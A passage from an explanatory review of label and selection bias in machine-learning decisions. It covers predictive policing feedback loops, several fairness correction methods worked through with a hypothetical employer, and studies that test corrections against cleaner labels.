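Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. But Lum and Isaac estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, based on a national health survey and a simulated copy of the city's population. They then ran the crime records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software, which uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The algorithm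 would have directed police to black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal.

To imitate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent police, a figure they assumed rather than measured. Over the simulated year, the algorithm predicted a growing gap between the places it had targeted and the rest of the city. The comparison with drug use also assumes that national survey answers hold for Oakland. And it assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live, as Lum says in *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias*, a summary for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. These assumptions would have to be badly wrong to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

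In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out why the loop occurs. They model the recorded crimes in two neighbourhoods as balls in an urn, red for one neighbourhood and black for the other. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the neighbourhood it represents and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

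If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting records and early luck, so the police never learn that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the police eventually send every patrol to the second neighbourhood. A small difference in crime becomes a total difference in patrols because a neighbourhood without patrols can't add to its own record. Neither result requires prejudice, because officers in the model find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

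Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates for Oakland. The area with the most past incidents had about 3.69 drug crimes a day and the next had 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the model eventually sent it all of them. Residents' reports weaken the effect, since people can call the police from places without patrols. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the equations give the first area about 60% of patrols, which is a few points too high. This result assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, which they may not do if residents of one area trust the police less.

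A simple correction works in the model. If police go to one neighbourhood 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, the software should discard 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and only 10% of those they discover in the second. This offsets the extra patrols, and the simulated forecasts then approached the true shares. Because the police know how often they visited each place, the relative crime rates are identifiable, including any real difference between them. But the correction accounts only for how often police visit. If officers make more arrests per crime in one neighbourhood, it will preserve that distortion, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might then fail.

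There is much less evidence from real deployments. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that examined PredPol's actual predictions, noted that few independent reviews of such software exist because the companies have not released their raw data. PredPol rejects the criticism and points out that its algorithm does not use race, but this is a poor defence because a feedback loop can arise from the locations and counts of recorded crimes alone. A better defence is that PredPol trains on crime reports rather than arrests. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that the Oakland data were also a version of the police department's crime reports. The loop should be weaker for burglary than for drug crime, because burglary victims usually call the police.

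In a randomised experiment in Los Angeles, police made more arrests in the places an algorithm had picked for extra patrols, but arrests there were lower or unchanged after adjusting for the higher crime rate. This is some evidence against a strong feedback loop, which would require extra patrols to lead to extra arrests. However, the adjustment relies on recorded crime. If the patrols increased recorded crime as well as arrests, the adjustment would have hidden part of their effect.

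## How correction algorithms work and what they assume

The correction for patrol data works because the police know how often they visited each neighbourhood. Employers, banks and hospitals seldom have comparable information about how their records became distorted, so most correction algorithms rely on an assumption instead. Often the assumption is the fairness condition itself, and a developer may make it unknowingly by choosing an option in a software package.

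We can compare these algorithms using the employer's files, which list 400 of A's 500 certificate holders and 200 of B's 500 as good workers. This is accurate in World 1, but in World 2 it misses half of B's good workers. Without correction, software trained on the files hires certificate holders only from A.

### Reweighting the records

One family of methods changes the training data. In *How to be fair?* (2024), Favier, Calders and colleagues analyse a well-known example, "reweighing", which Calders had earlier devised with Faisal Kamiran. The developer supplies each person's features, group and recorded label. The method then weights each record by the number of people who would share its group and label if the two were unrelated, divided by the number who actually do.

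Of the employer's 2,000 workers, 30% have good records. If group and label were unrelated, each group would have 300 workers with good records and 700 with poor ones, so the weights are as follows.

| | Recorded as good | Recorded as poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 400 × 0.75 = 300 | 600 × 1.167 = 700 |
| Group B | 200 × 1.5 = 300 | 800 × 0.875 = 700 |

The developer trains an ordinary model on the weighted records. Its score for A's certificate holders falls from 80% to 72%, and its score for B's rises from 40% to 53%. Both scores are now above 50%, so the software hires certificate holders from both groups. This cuts the errors from 500 to 200 in World 2 but raises them from 300 to 400 in World 1.

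No step of the method detects distortion. It removes any association between group and label, whatever the cause, so a developer who uses it to recover the truth assumes that the base rates are really equal. Even in World 2 the correction is incomplete, since the true figure for B's certificate holders is 80%. If the employer had only 500 jobs and filled them from the highest score down, group A would still get all of them.

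Resampling has much the same effect as reweighting, but duplicates some records and drops others. Massaging, a cruder method, ranks people with a model and then switches the labels of borderline cases from good to poor in one group and from poor to good in the other.

### Constraining the training

Other methods leave the data unchanged and alter what the training minimises. The developer supplies the records and a fairness condition, and the software looks for the model that makes the fewest errors on those records while meeting the condition. In practice, it often minimises the number of errors plus a penalty for breaking the condition.

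Suppose the condition is demographic parity. On the employer's files, hiring only from A produces 300 errors and leaves a gap of 50 percentage points between the groups' hiring rates. Hiring from both groups produces 400 errors and leaves no gap. The software will therefore switch to hiring from both only if the developer sets the penalty above two errors per percentage point, so a penalty of one produces no correction.

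*Equal opportunity*, a popular alternative, requires the same true positive rate in each group but doesn't limit false positives. Hiring only from A fails this requirement because it finds all of A's recorded good workers and none of B's. Hiring certificate holders from both groups finds all the recorded good workers in each, and it makes fewer recorded errors than any other rule that meets the requirement. Equal opportunity therefore leads to the same decision as demographic parity in either world.

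### Setting group thresholds afterwards

A developer can also keep the model and change only the cut-off scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give a method that needs each person's score, group and recorded outcome, but not the features behind the score. It calculates the true and false positive rates in each group for every possible cut-off, then picks the pair of cut-offs with the lowest expected loss that meets the fairness condition. They prove that if the original scores are the best possible predictions of the recorded outcome, no model built from scratch to meet the same condition would do better.

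Based on the employer's files, certificate holders score 80% in group A and 40% in group B, and everyone else scores zero. To satisfy equal opportunity, the method can leave group A's cut-off at 50% and lower group B's to, say, 30%.

Equalized odds is harder to meet because the false positive rates must match too. Hiring only certificate holders means hiring 16.7% of the workers recorded as poor in A's files and 37.5% of those in B's. B's rate can't fall unless the employer turns away some of B's good workers, so raising A's rate adds the fewest errors. The software does this by hiring a random quarter of the people in A who have no certificate. In World 2 this adds 125 mistakes, even though hiring only certificate holders would already have satisfied equalized odds on the true outcomes.

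Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this loss of performance. The corrected system performs only as well as its predictions for the worst-predicted group, so the decision-maker has a reason to collect better data on that group. This seems right if the problem is a lack of informative features. In World 2, though, the employer needs better labels, and a new feature that predicts the existing labels more accurately wouldn't help.

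Equal opportunity and equalized odds don't assume equal base rates, which is partly why Hardt and colleagues prefer them to demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues take the recorded outcome as true and try to remove gaps in error rates between groups.

They also show that their method can't determine why a gap in error rates exists, even when every label is correct. In one of their scenarios, a lender has a financial record that depends on group only through repayment, and improves its predictions by adding each applicant's group or a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, and the lender scores people by wealth alone. They chose the numbers so that scores, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. Equalized odds requires the first lender to stop profiling by group, but it requires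 the second to adjust each applicant's wealth according to group, which many people would call discrimination.

### When equal opportunity finds the best rule

The methods so far aim to make decisions fair by some measure, but others claim to recover the truth. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2020) asked when a fairness constraint would lead software trained on distorted records to the rule that is actually most accurate.

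In their model, group B makes up a share *r* of the population. The best possible rule selects the same share of each group, and everyone's true label disagrees with that rule with the same probability η, which is below one half. Together these conditions make the true base rates equal. A's records are accurate, but B's go wrong in two steps:

1. Each positive stays in the data with probability β₁, and each negative with probability β₀.
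2. Each positive that remains becomes a recorded negative with probability ν.

The theorem says that, among all rules that meet equal opportunity on the distorted records, the best rule makes the fewest recorded errors, provided that

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₁ − ηβ₀] > 0

and

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2η) + *r*[(1 − η)β₀ − η(1 − 2ν)β₁] > 0.

If the first condition fails badly enough to make the left side negative, the software will reject everybody, and if the second fails the same way, it will accept everybody.

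The proof has two main parts. First, the best rule passes the equal-opportunity test even on the distorted records, because the distortion affects B's positives at random, whatever their features. The rule therefore selects the same share of the recorded positives as of the true ones. Second, the constraint addresses the main danger, that the software could make fewer errors on those records by rejecting everyone in B. It would then have to reject everyone in A too, which would add many errors because A's records are accurate.

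The constraint can give considerable protection. Suppose the groups are the same size, η is 20% and nobody is missing from the data. Without a constraint, the software starts rejecting everyone in B once managers overlook more than 37.5% of the group's good workers. Adding the constraint keeps the software on the best rule until managers overlook 75%, and the developer doesn't need to know the actual share.

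Blum and Stangl show that equalized odds works when positives are missing from the data but fails when they are mislabeled. The employer's 125 extra mistakes illustrate why it fails. Requiring calibration on data with missing positives can be worse than doing nothing. Blum and Stangl also rule out demographic parity for both kinds of distortion. That looks like a mistake for wrong labels, because changing a label doesn't change who is in the data, and the best rule still selects both groups at the same rate.

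Reweighting can fail when the two distortions combine. In an example from the paper, scaled here to 1,200 people in group B, 300 are positive and 900 are negative. Two-thirds of the negatives go missing, and half the positives are mislabeled as negative. The remaining data cover 600 people, of whom 150 (25%) are recorded as positive. This matches both group B's true base rate and group A's, so reweighting changes nothing. But only half of the 300 people whom the best rule would select now have a positive label, and any further distortion would lead the software to reject them all.

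The theorem assumes equal base rates, which Blum and Stangl acknowledge may not be realistic everywhere. They defend the assumption with the example of crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption also lets a developer who prefers reweighting calculate ν by comparing the groups' recorded rates. For the employer, the result would be right in World 2 but wrong in World 1.

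Another important condition is that the distortion does not depend on people's features. If managers overlooked B's certificate holders more often than its other good workers, the best rule would appear to miss too many good workers in B, and the constraint would exclude it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) proves a similar recovery result for any set of candidate rules whose best member is fair and robust, provided the bias parameters meet certain simple conditions. The result does not cover World 1, where the most accurate rule hires only from A and so is not fair in the required sense.

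### A labeller who stays close to the truth

Jiang and Nachum (2020), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the person who assigns the labels is trying to be accurate. They also assume that the true labels satisfy some fairness condition, which the recorded labels violate by some amount. The recorded labels are then assumed to be the closest to the true ones among all labellings that violate the condition by that amount.

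They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let *t* be the true probability that a person with certain features is a good worker, and *u* the probability that the labeller records one. The divergence for that person is

*u* log(*u*/*t*) + (1 − *u*) log[(1 − *u*)/(1 − *t*)].

Suppose the fairness condition is demographic parity and the labeller gives group B too few good labels. To find the closest labelling, one adds λ*u* for each member of B, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier (a number that stands for the pressure to break the condition), and sets the derivative with respect to *u* to zero:

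log[*u*/(1 − *u*)] − log[*t*/(1 − *t*)] + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

*t*/(1 − *t*) = e^λ × *u*/(1 − *u*).

So the true odds are the recorded odds times the same number, e^λ, for everyone in B. The developer can make this correction without changing any labels by giving B's positive records e^λ times the weight of its negative ones. To find λ, the algorithm trains a model, checks whether B still receives too few positive predictions, adjusts λ and trains again.

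In the employer's files, demographic parity requires B's certificate holders to reach 80%. Their recorded odds are 2 to 3 and the target odds are 4 to 1, so e^λ, the factor that multiplies the odds, is 6. The corrected figure of 80% is the true rate in World 2, but it is double the true rate of 40% in World 1. The data determine λ only because the developer has already assumed that the true labels meet demographic parity.

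The recovery in World 2 is also partly luck, because everyone there with any chance of being a good worker has the same chance. Suppose some of B's workers had a true chance of 20% and managers overlooked half of the good workers among them too. Their recorded chance would be 10% and the right multiplier for them would be 2.25, so no single multiplier would correct the whole group. Jiang and Nachum describe a different kind of labeller from a manager who overlooks good workers at random.

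One of their experiments shows how much the method relies on what the analyst already knows. They took a standard set of handwritten digits and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training examples to "2". Then they told the algorithm to predict "2" for 10% of images, the rate in the true labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 97.0%, compared with 88.2% without correction and 97.9% after training on the true labels. The correction worked well, but a bank that knew the true repayment rate in each group would already know whether the gap in its records was real.

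They also ran the method on five standard fairness datasets, including COMPAS, where enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 31.5% to 35.4%. Those tests counted errors against the recorded labels, so they can't show whether the method got closer to the truth.

### When the conflict with accuracy disappears

Results like the one on COMPAS have led people to talk about a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The employer faces this trade-off in World 1, but in World 2 the bad labels only make it appear to exist, because the rule that looks less accurate when judged against the files is actually more accurate.

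Wick, Panda and Tristan showed this with simulations in *Unlocking fairness* (2019), which Favier and colleagues re-examine. They generated data in which the groups had equal base rates and people with the same features had the same chance of a good outcome. They then added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, trained several models on the result, and tested them on both fair and biased data. With label bias, the models that penalised a demographic gap became fairer and more accurate on the fair data, but with selection bias, most of the corrected models did badly.

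Favier and colleagues explain that when labels are wrong, the people in the dataset are still a representative sample, so a rule that selects both groups at equal rates in the dataset also does so in the population. This no longer holds when people are missing from the dataset. Favier and colleagues prove that if selection bias has hurt one group and not the other, the true probabilities, averaged over the dataset, will generally show a gap between the groups. Training a model to remove that gap therefore moves its predictions away from the true probabilities.

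In the earlier example, 250 of B's 400 good workers left before the employer started keeping records. Suppose that, as in the other cases, all the good workers and 100 of the poor ones in each group hold certificates. B's file then has 250 certificate holders, 150 of them good. Uncorrected software will hire certificate holders from both groups, since most are good in each, and this is the best rule. But it selects 50% of A's file and only 33% of B's. If the developer requires demographic parity on the file, the most accurate way to achieve it is to turn away a third of A's certificate holders. Among 1,000 future applicants from each group, the employer would then hire 33% of A and 50% of B, and make 300 errors in total instead of 200.

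In simulations by Wick and colleagues, one corrected model performed well under selection bias. It measured the demographic gap on a separate, unbiased sample of people, using their features but not needing their labels. The employer could do the same with a list of all recent applicants, and would find that half of each group hold certificates and that the uncorrected rule needs no change.

Reweighting also suits this case better. It gives certificate holders in both groups the same score, as it should, though at 73% the score is a little below the true 80%. Favier and colleagues show that the weights multiply each group's odds by a constant, which undoes selection bias when the overall share of positives in the file is right. Jiang and Nachum's formula has the same form, although they present it as a correction for wrong labels. In simulations, Favier and colleagues found that reweighting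 did less well against selection bias than their theory predicted, and they could only guess at the reason.

Their theory offers a partial check on a developer's assumptions. In one of their invented datasets, 71% of men have a positive label, including every man with a doctorate and no man whose highest degree is a bachelor's. Random label errors among men would have broken these patterns, so the men's labels must be right. Only 27% of women have a positive label, but two-thirds of women with doctorates do. Random errors can therefore have removed at most a third of the women's positive labels, which puts their true base rate at no more than about 41%, still well below the men's 71%. Equal base rates plus random label errors can't have produced these data.

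The employer's files pass the same check with any shared base rate from 40% to 50%, but they would also pass in World 1. Favier and colleagues point out that correcting for any one of the remaining possible distortions amounts to choosing a particular threshold for each group.

### Writing the bias down

The methods above build the assumption about bias into a constraint or a set of weights. *ProbLog4Fairness* has the user write that assumption as a short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules that hold with stated probabilities. For example, the user might write a rule that a loan officer refuses 10% of the applicants from poor neighbourhoods who could repay.

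During training, a neural network predicts the true label, and the program converts this into a prediction of the recorded label. It then compares the second prediction with the label in the file and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. If the employer specifies that managers overlook half of B's good workers, the network must give B's certificate holders a score of 80%, because half of 80% is the 40% in the file. If the employer specifies that managers overlook nobody, the score stays at 40%. The method can give the right score in either case, provided the employer knows what share of good workers managers overlook.

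ProbLog has an advantage over methods that always aim for equality because it can preserve real differences between groups. In one simulation, the researchers gave the groups different true base rates and then added label bias. The other methods forced the gap to zero, while ProbLog, given the correct error rate, removed only the part caused by the bias. In another simulation, the true error rate was 30%, and the researchers deliberately gave ProbLog incorrect rates to compare. The results were best at the correct rate but changed little when the rate was slightly off.

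The software can't find the error rate from the files alone, so the researchers expect users to take it from outside knowledge or from a small sample that has both the recorded and the correct labels. Users can also model past injustice with the software, such as discrimination that lowered incomes and made default more likely. The corrected predictions then estimate who would repay in a world the user considers just, and they may be wrong about who will actually repay.

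When the error rate is unknown, an analyst can prepare for the worst case. In *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at a symposium during the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Liou (2026) assumes that label errors depend on group and looks for the model whose worst-case performance across the possible errors is best (a minimax approach). This means minimising the observed risk (the average loss on the recorded labels) minus a correction that has an explicit formula, so training needs only the biased data. In experiments on partly artificial datasets, Liou's methods were fairer and more accurate on the unbiased data than ordinary training.

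The employer example shows how subtracting a correction can change which hiring policy appears to make fewer errors. In the files, a good worker whom managers overlooked counts as an error if the employer hires that person and as a success if it doesn't. World 2 has 200 such workers. Hiring from both groups produces 400 recorded errors, and subtracting 200 leaves 200. Hiring only from A produces 300 recorded errors, and adding 200 gives 500.

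A minimax employer who didn't know how many good workers managers had overlooked would choose the policy with fewer errors in its worst case. Hiring from both groups makes the most errors, 400, if the files are right. Hiring from A only makes the most errors if managers overlooked as many of B's good workers as the employer thinks possible. If that maximum is at most a third of B's good workers, hiring from A only has the better worst case, and if it is higher, hiring from both does.

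### When the assumption is wrong

The best argument for correction is that leaving the records alone also involves an assumption, since ordinary training treats the error rate as zero. That may be far less plausible than an estimate based on surveys, audits or knowledge of how the managers behave. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* argues that the usual reliance on observed accuracy partly confuses what people have recorded with what they want to know. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove that a model made to treat groups fairly according to biased labels will be miscalibrated for groups on the true labels.

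The employer can use this argument without being certain which world it is in. Suppose it gives World 2 a probability of *w* and World 1 a probability of 1 − *w*. It can then expect 300 + 200*w* errors if it hires only from A, and 400 − 200*w* if it corrects the files and hires from both groups. The second number is smaller when *w* is above a quarter. So an employer that wants to make the fewest mistakes should correct its files even if it thinks they are probably accurate, unless it is at least 75% sure.

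A false assumption can also lead to the right decision. If managers overlooked a third of B's good workers, B's true base rate would be 30% and A's 40%. An employer who assumed equal base rates would be wrong, but would hire from both groups and make 300 errors instead of 400. Jiang and Nachum's method would still give B's certificate holders a score of 80% when the correct figure is 60%, which would matter if the employer used the scores to set pay or to choose between people.

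But the same reasoning counts against correction when the evidence of distortion is weak. If *w* is 10%, correcting adds 60 expected errors. Falsely assuming that groups are equal can also push the correction in the wrong direction when distortion has hidden a real gap, as in the hospital programme that chose patients by predicted cost.

Developers who are right about the base rates can still be wrong about the kind of label error. In *Label Bias, Label Shift*, Brown and Dai trained several correction methods on data with different patterns of label errors. Most of the methods worked well. The results of one, which adjusts a model's outputs after training, depended heavily on whether the errors affected only the disadvantaged group's positives or also the other group's negatives, and much less on the number of errors. Brown and Dai trained only on data with equal true base rates, so their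 reassuring results don't extend to a case like World 1. They observe that much of the research on label bias also assumes equal true base rates and attributes any recorded gap to errors in the labels.

The developer can't discover such a mistake by testing the corrected model on the same files, because the results would be the same whether the correction had prevented 300 real errors or caused 100.

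## Tests of correction against cleaner evidence

Researchers usually test a correction as the employer would, by setting aside some records and counting how often the corrected model disagrees with them. If those records contain the distortion the correction is meant to remove, a correction that works will look like a mistake, as it does for the employer in World 2. Lenders (2024) remarks in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* that it makes little sense to aim for high accuracy on labels that nobody believes.

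Researchers still commonly compare correction methods without cleaner labels to test against. *No evaluation without fair representation* (Legast, Calders and Fouss, 2025) lists nine earlier comparisons, seven of which lacked such labels.

### Spoiling good labels on purpose

The easiest way to get two sets of labels is to treat one set as correct and corrupt a copy of it. *De-biased Representation Learning for Fairness with Unreliable Labels* (2022), a typical example, treats the labels in the Adult and COMPAS datasets as clean, then flips up to 45% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative and the same share of the other group's negative labels to positive. It trains models on the corrupted labels and tests them against the originals.

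Tests like this can expose a bad correction. In *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021), two fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups, but partly by moving predictions away from the true labels. The weakness is that the test assumes the COMPAS labels, which record arrests, are clean. Lenders adds that developers may simulate the kind of bias their method was built to remove, which makes the method look better than it is.

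Legast and colleagues chose their starting data more carefully, using grades from a Portuguese course and results from two online university courses, where men and women passed at nearly the same rate. To create label bias, they subtracted a penalty from one sex's scores, added random noise and reapplied the pass mark. They then compared eight correction procedures on both versions of the test data.

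On one of the online courses, the two procedures that came closest to the original results looked poor on the damaged labels. Both changed the model's least certain predictions in favour of the penalised group. Massaging, leaving out sex, and adjusting predictions to meet equalized odds all looked good on the damaged labels but lost much accuracy on the original ones.

Selection bias also made the test results misleading, but in a different way. When the researchers removed disadvantaged students who had passed and advantaged students who had failed, a corrected model that showed no gap on the remaining students was actually biased against the advantaged group. Removing disadvantaged students at random did almost no harm beyond shrinking the dataset.

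Legast and colleagues chose their data because the groups were nearly equal, and they graded each correction by how well it recovered that near-equality, so these results can't show what the same corrections would do to a real gap. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* simulates a bank where men and women can really differ in creditworthiness and the measurement of that difference can be skewed. When the measurement of repayment was skewed, the only corrections tested there that worked were leaving out gender and enforcing demographic parity after training.

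### Exam results and human guesses

Artificial errors are usually more regular than human ones, so Lenders and Toon Calders collected biased judgments from real people. Volunteers ranked high-school students, whose exam results were already known, eight at a time from short profiles that included details such as sex, study time and alcohol consumption. Some volunteers first saw material suggesting that boys do worse at school.

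In the biased label, the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight counted as failing, the two highest-ranked counted as passing, and the middle four kept their real results.

| | Girls | Boys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 84% | 81% |
| Passed according to the biased label | 76% | 58% |
| Share of real passes labelled as failures | 15% | 30% |

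The label errors turned a real gap of 3.5 percentage points into one of about 18. They also followed stereotypes about traits other than sex. Of the 272 students who reported less than two hours of study, 94 had passed but were labeled as failing. Boys made up about two-thirds of those 272. Many correction methods assume that errors occur at random within a group, which was not the case here.

Lenders trained four corrections on the biased label and tested them on the exam results. Massaging and a method that adds a demographic parity constraint to training both narrowed the gap between boys and girls, but they predicted the exam results less accurately than an uncorrected model. Lenders calls this window dressing because more boys were predicted to pass, but often the wrong ones. Both methods would have looked effective if they had been tested on the biased label. A method that looks for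 students treated differently from similar students of the other sex did better, at least when combined with logistic regression.

In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) ran ten methods on the same students. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the human guesses, the familiar trade-off, but more accurate when measured against the exam results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the exam results.

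Both studies found that the biased label is a poor basis for ranking methods, but they differ on how often correction helps. With only 856 students and different models in each study, it is hard to say why. The exam results are also an imperfect standard of fairness, because some students may have had private tutors.

### Applicants who do not exist

An experiment can fix the true gap between groups in advance. In an audit study, researchers send employers applications from fictitious people. They write the resumes themselves, so they can give the applicants equivalent skills and experience and vary only a name or an age. Any other features then differ between groups only by chance. If employers call one group back more often, the difference can't come from the applicants' qualifications.

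*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections on data from an experiment of this kind. David Neumark, Ian Burn and Patrick Button had sent 40,208 resumes to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, for work in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security. The applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old, and Sariola and colleagues merged the two older groups. In the data they used, employers called back 19% of younger applicants and 14% of older ones. This gap is discrimination in the sense that employers treated equivalent applications differently because of age. The experiment doesn't test whether real applicants of different ages would do the job equally well.

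The models learned to predict callbacks from age and from features such as typing speed, college attendance and spelling mistakes, which Sariola and colleagues list in an earlier version of the paper. To repair the labels, the researchers first trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and ran every resume through it twice, once as a younger applicant and once as an older one. The difference,

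τ(*x*) = P(callback | *x*, younger) − P(callback | *x*, older),

estimates how much youth helped a person with features *x*. The algorithm cancels the callback of the younger applicant with the largest τ, gives a callback to an older applicant whose age seems to have cost them one, and repeats until the two callback rates match. Applied to the whole dataset, this would take about 408 changes in each group and leave both rates near 15.6%. (The published pseudocode picks the older applicants with the *smallest* τ. That doesn't fit the paper's own description and may be a slip.)

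The test used a simpler correction, which randomly deletes from the training data older applicants who got no callback until both age groups have the same callback rate. Each model then selected for callbacks the 16% of test applicants it scored highest. The gap in the table is the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive gap means the model favours younger applicants.

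| Random forest trained on | Labels used in the test | False positive gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original data | Original | 0.038 |
| Data with equalized callback rates | Original | −0.031 |
| Data with equalized callback rates | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired data | Repaired | 0.017 |

Equalizing the rates seems to have overshot on the original labels, leaving a preference for older applicants, but on the repaired labels a model trained in the same way still prefers younger ones. The direction of the preference changes because a young applicant whom employers favoured counts as a correct pick under the original label, but as a false positive once the repair changes that label to no callback. Changing fairly few labels can have a large effect. In the paper's illustration, with 100 people in each group who got no callback, relabelling 20 per group raises the gap from 10 points to 31.

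Training on repaired labels gave the smallest gap but lowered AUC by about one point. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random applicant who got a callback above a random one who didn't. The uncorrected forest had an AUC of only about 0.576, where 0.5 is chance, so none of these models predicted callbacks well. The same procedure repaired both the training and the test labels, so part of the improvement to 0.017 may come from the model learning patterns the procedure introduced.

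The discrepancy was larger for a neural network, which had a gap of 0.095 on repaired labels after equalization. When Sariola and colleagues doubled the discrimination in the data, the equalized random forest had a gap of −0.038 on ordinary labels and 0.133 on repaired ones. Training on repaired labels kept the gap to 0.049 but lowered AUC by about two points.

The researchers also imitated the selection bias of ordinary hiring data. Speaking Spanish raised an applicant's chance of a callback and was unrelated to age in the experiment. The researchers dropped resumes until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. The equalized neural network then appeared to disfavour younger applicants by 0.11 on ordinary labels, but older applicants by 0.27 on repaired labels.

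This last result is harder to interpret than the others because some of the 0.27 may be a real difference in a useful skill, which the repair treats as discrimination. An employer who needs Spanish speakers would now have a reason to call more of the younger applicants, yet the repair still moves the callback rates closer together.

That difficulty would arise in almost any ordinary hiring data. The repair can be stopped at the right point because the researchers made the applicants equal, but an employer can't tell from its own files what the correct gap is. Sariola and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested one dataset and had no measure of who would have been a good worker.

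An employer could still use the method to study its managers by asking them to rate files describing imaginary workers who are identical except for group. If the managers approve 80% of the files marked A but only 40% of the same files marked B, they are overlooking half of the B workers they would have approved in A, and the employer has good reason to believe it is in World 2. If they approve both equally often, World 1 becomes much more plausible. The test works even if the real groups differ, as long as managers judge imaginary workers roughly as they judge real ones.

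### Two outlines of the same tumour

In medical imaging, experts can sometimes supply the cleaner labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) studies software that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans and usually does worse for younger women. The dataset of 1,506 patients has two outlines of each tumour, one from an expert radiologist and one from older software. Many imaging datasets contain only machine-made outlines.

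Parikh and colleagues trained a model on the expert outlines, using equal numbers of patients from three age groups. They scored it from 0 to 1 by how well its outlines overlapped with the reference. The gap between the best- and worst-scoring age groups was 0.056 when the reference was the machine-made outlines and 0.040 when it was the expert outlines. The flawed machine-made labels had inflated the gap by 40%, but most of the gap remained with the expert labels.

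The remainder is probably related to differences in the tumours. Those in the youngest group were on average 66% larger than those in the oldest and varied more in size. Giving each age group the same mix of easy and hard cases reduced the gap only to 0.036. The experts may also be less accurate on younger women, whose denser breast tissue can hide the edge of a tumour, so the 0.040 may be inaccurate.

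Training on the machine-made outlines did more damage than testing on them. A model trained on them had a gap of 0.066 when measured against the experts' outlines, two-thirds wider than before. This is a concern for developers who use one model's output to label training data for the next.

Flawed labels can also hide a gap, as they did in the celebrity photographs from *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* when the researchers shrank more of the women's outlines. Expanding the outlines exaggerated the gap instead. When half of the women's outlines were too large, the measured gap was 8.3 points and the true gap was 1.7. An auditor can't tell whether to adjust a measured gap up or down without knowing how the labels went wrong.

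In the same experiments, the researchers tested several standard corrections against the undamaged outlines. With half of the women's outlines shrunk, the uncorrected model had a true gap of 5.5 points. With a fairness constraint, the gap was between 5.6 and 5.8 points, and methods that hide group differences inside the model did no better. The researchers' own method reduced the gap to 0.5 points by learning each group's labelling style separately, then drawing everyone's outline in the style of the group with better labels.

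The developer therefore has to know which group that is. An automatic version picks the group whose labels are easier for the model to learn, but it cut the gap only to 4.2. The researchers point out that a group may be easier to learn because its images are simpler. If every group has bad labels, the method reproduces them.

They also tried to detect bad labels without using any clean ones, by flagging places where a model confidently disagreed with the outline it was given. The share of suspected errors among women rose from 3.1% with no damage to 15.0% when half the outlines were damaged. When all of them were damaged, the signal weakened because the model had learned the damaged outlines as normal. Such a check can catch inconsistent labelling, but it would be much less useful against managers who had always applied the same prejudice.

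### Scoring applications against a rubric

The remaining approach changes the model's inputs. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then added an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracted an average of *b* points from women's.

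Software can't use essays and reference letters directly, so developers commonly convert them into embeddings, long lists of numbers that summarise a text. Isley and colleagues left out gender, but the embeddings gave it away. A model could tell men's applications from women's with an AUC of 99.6%. To measure the effect, the researchers rewrote each application with male or female names, pronouns and similar cues. Their theory predicts that switching an application from female to male changes its score by

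(change when *b* is zero) + 2*b* × *d*,

where *d* is how much the switch raises the apparent probability that the applicant is a man. They estimated *d* at 0.91 and the first term at −0.64. With *b* at 1, the same application would gain about 1.2 points by appearing to come from a man. With *b* at 2.5, a policy of admitting the top 20% let in almost no women.

The formula suggests bringing *d* close to zero as a remedy. Removing names and pronouns wasn't enough, since a model could still identify gender with an AUC of 81.3%. Isley and colleagues instead worked with admissions staff to write 396 rubric items on matters such as coursework, work experience and the content of reference letters, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 models score every application on them. A model could identify gender from these scores with an AUC of only 61.7%.

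Predictions based on the rubric barely changed when the gender cues changed. They also produced the most gender-balanced classes and the highest original scores of any method compared, at every level of injected bias. Adding the embeddings back improved predictions of the biased scores but worsened predictions of the original ones, as expected from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result on extra features.

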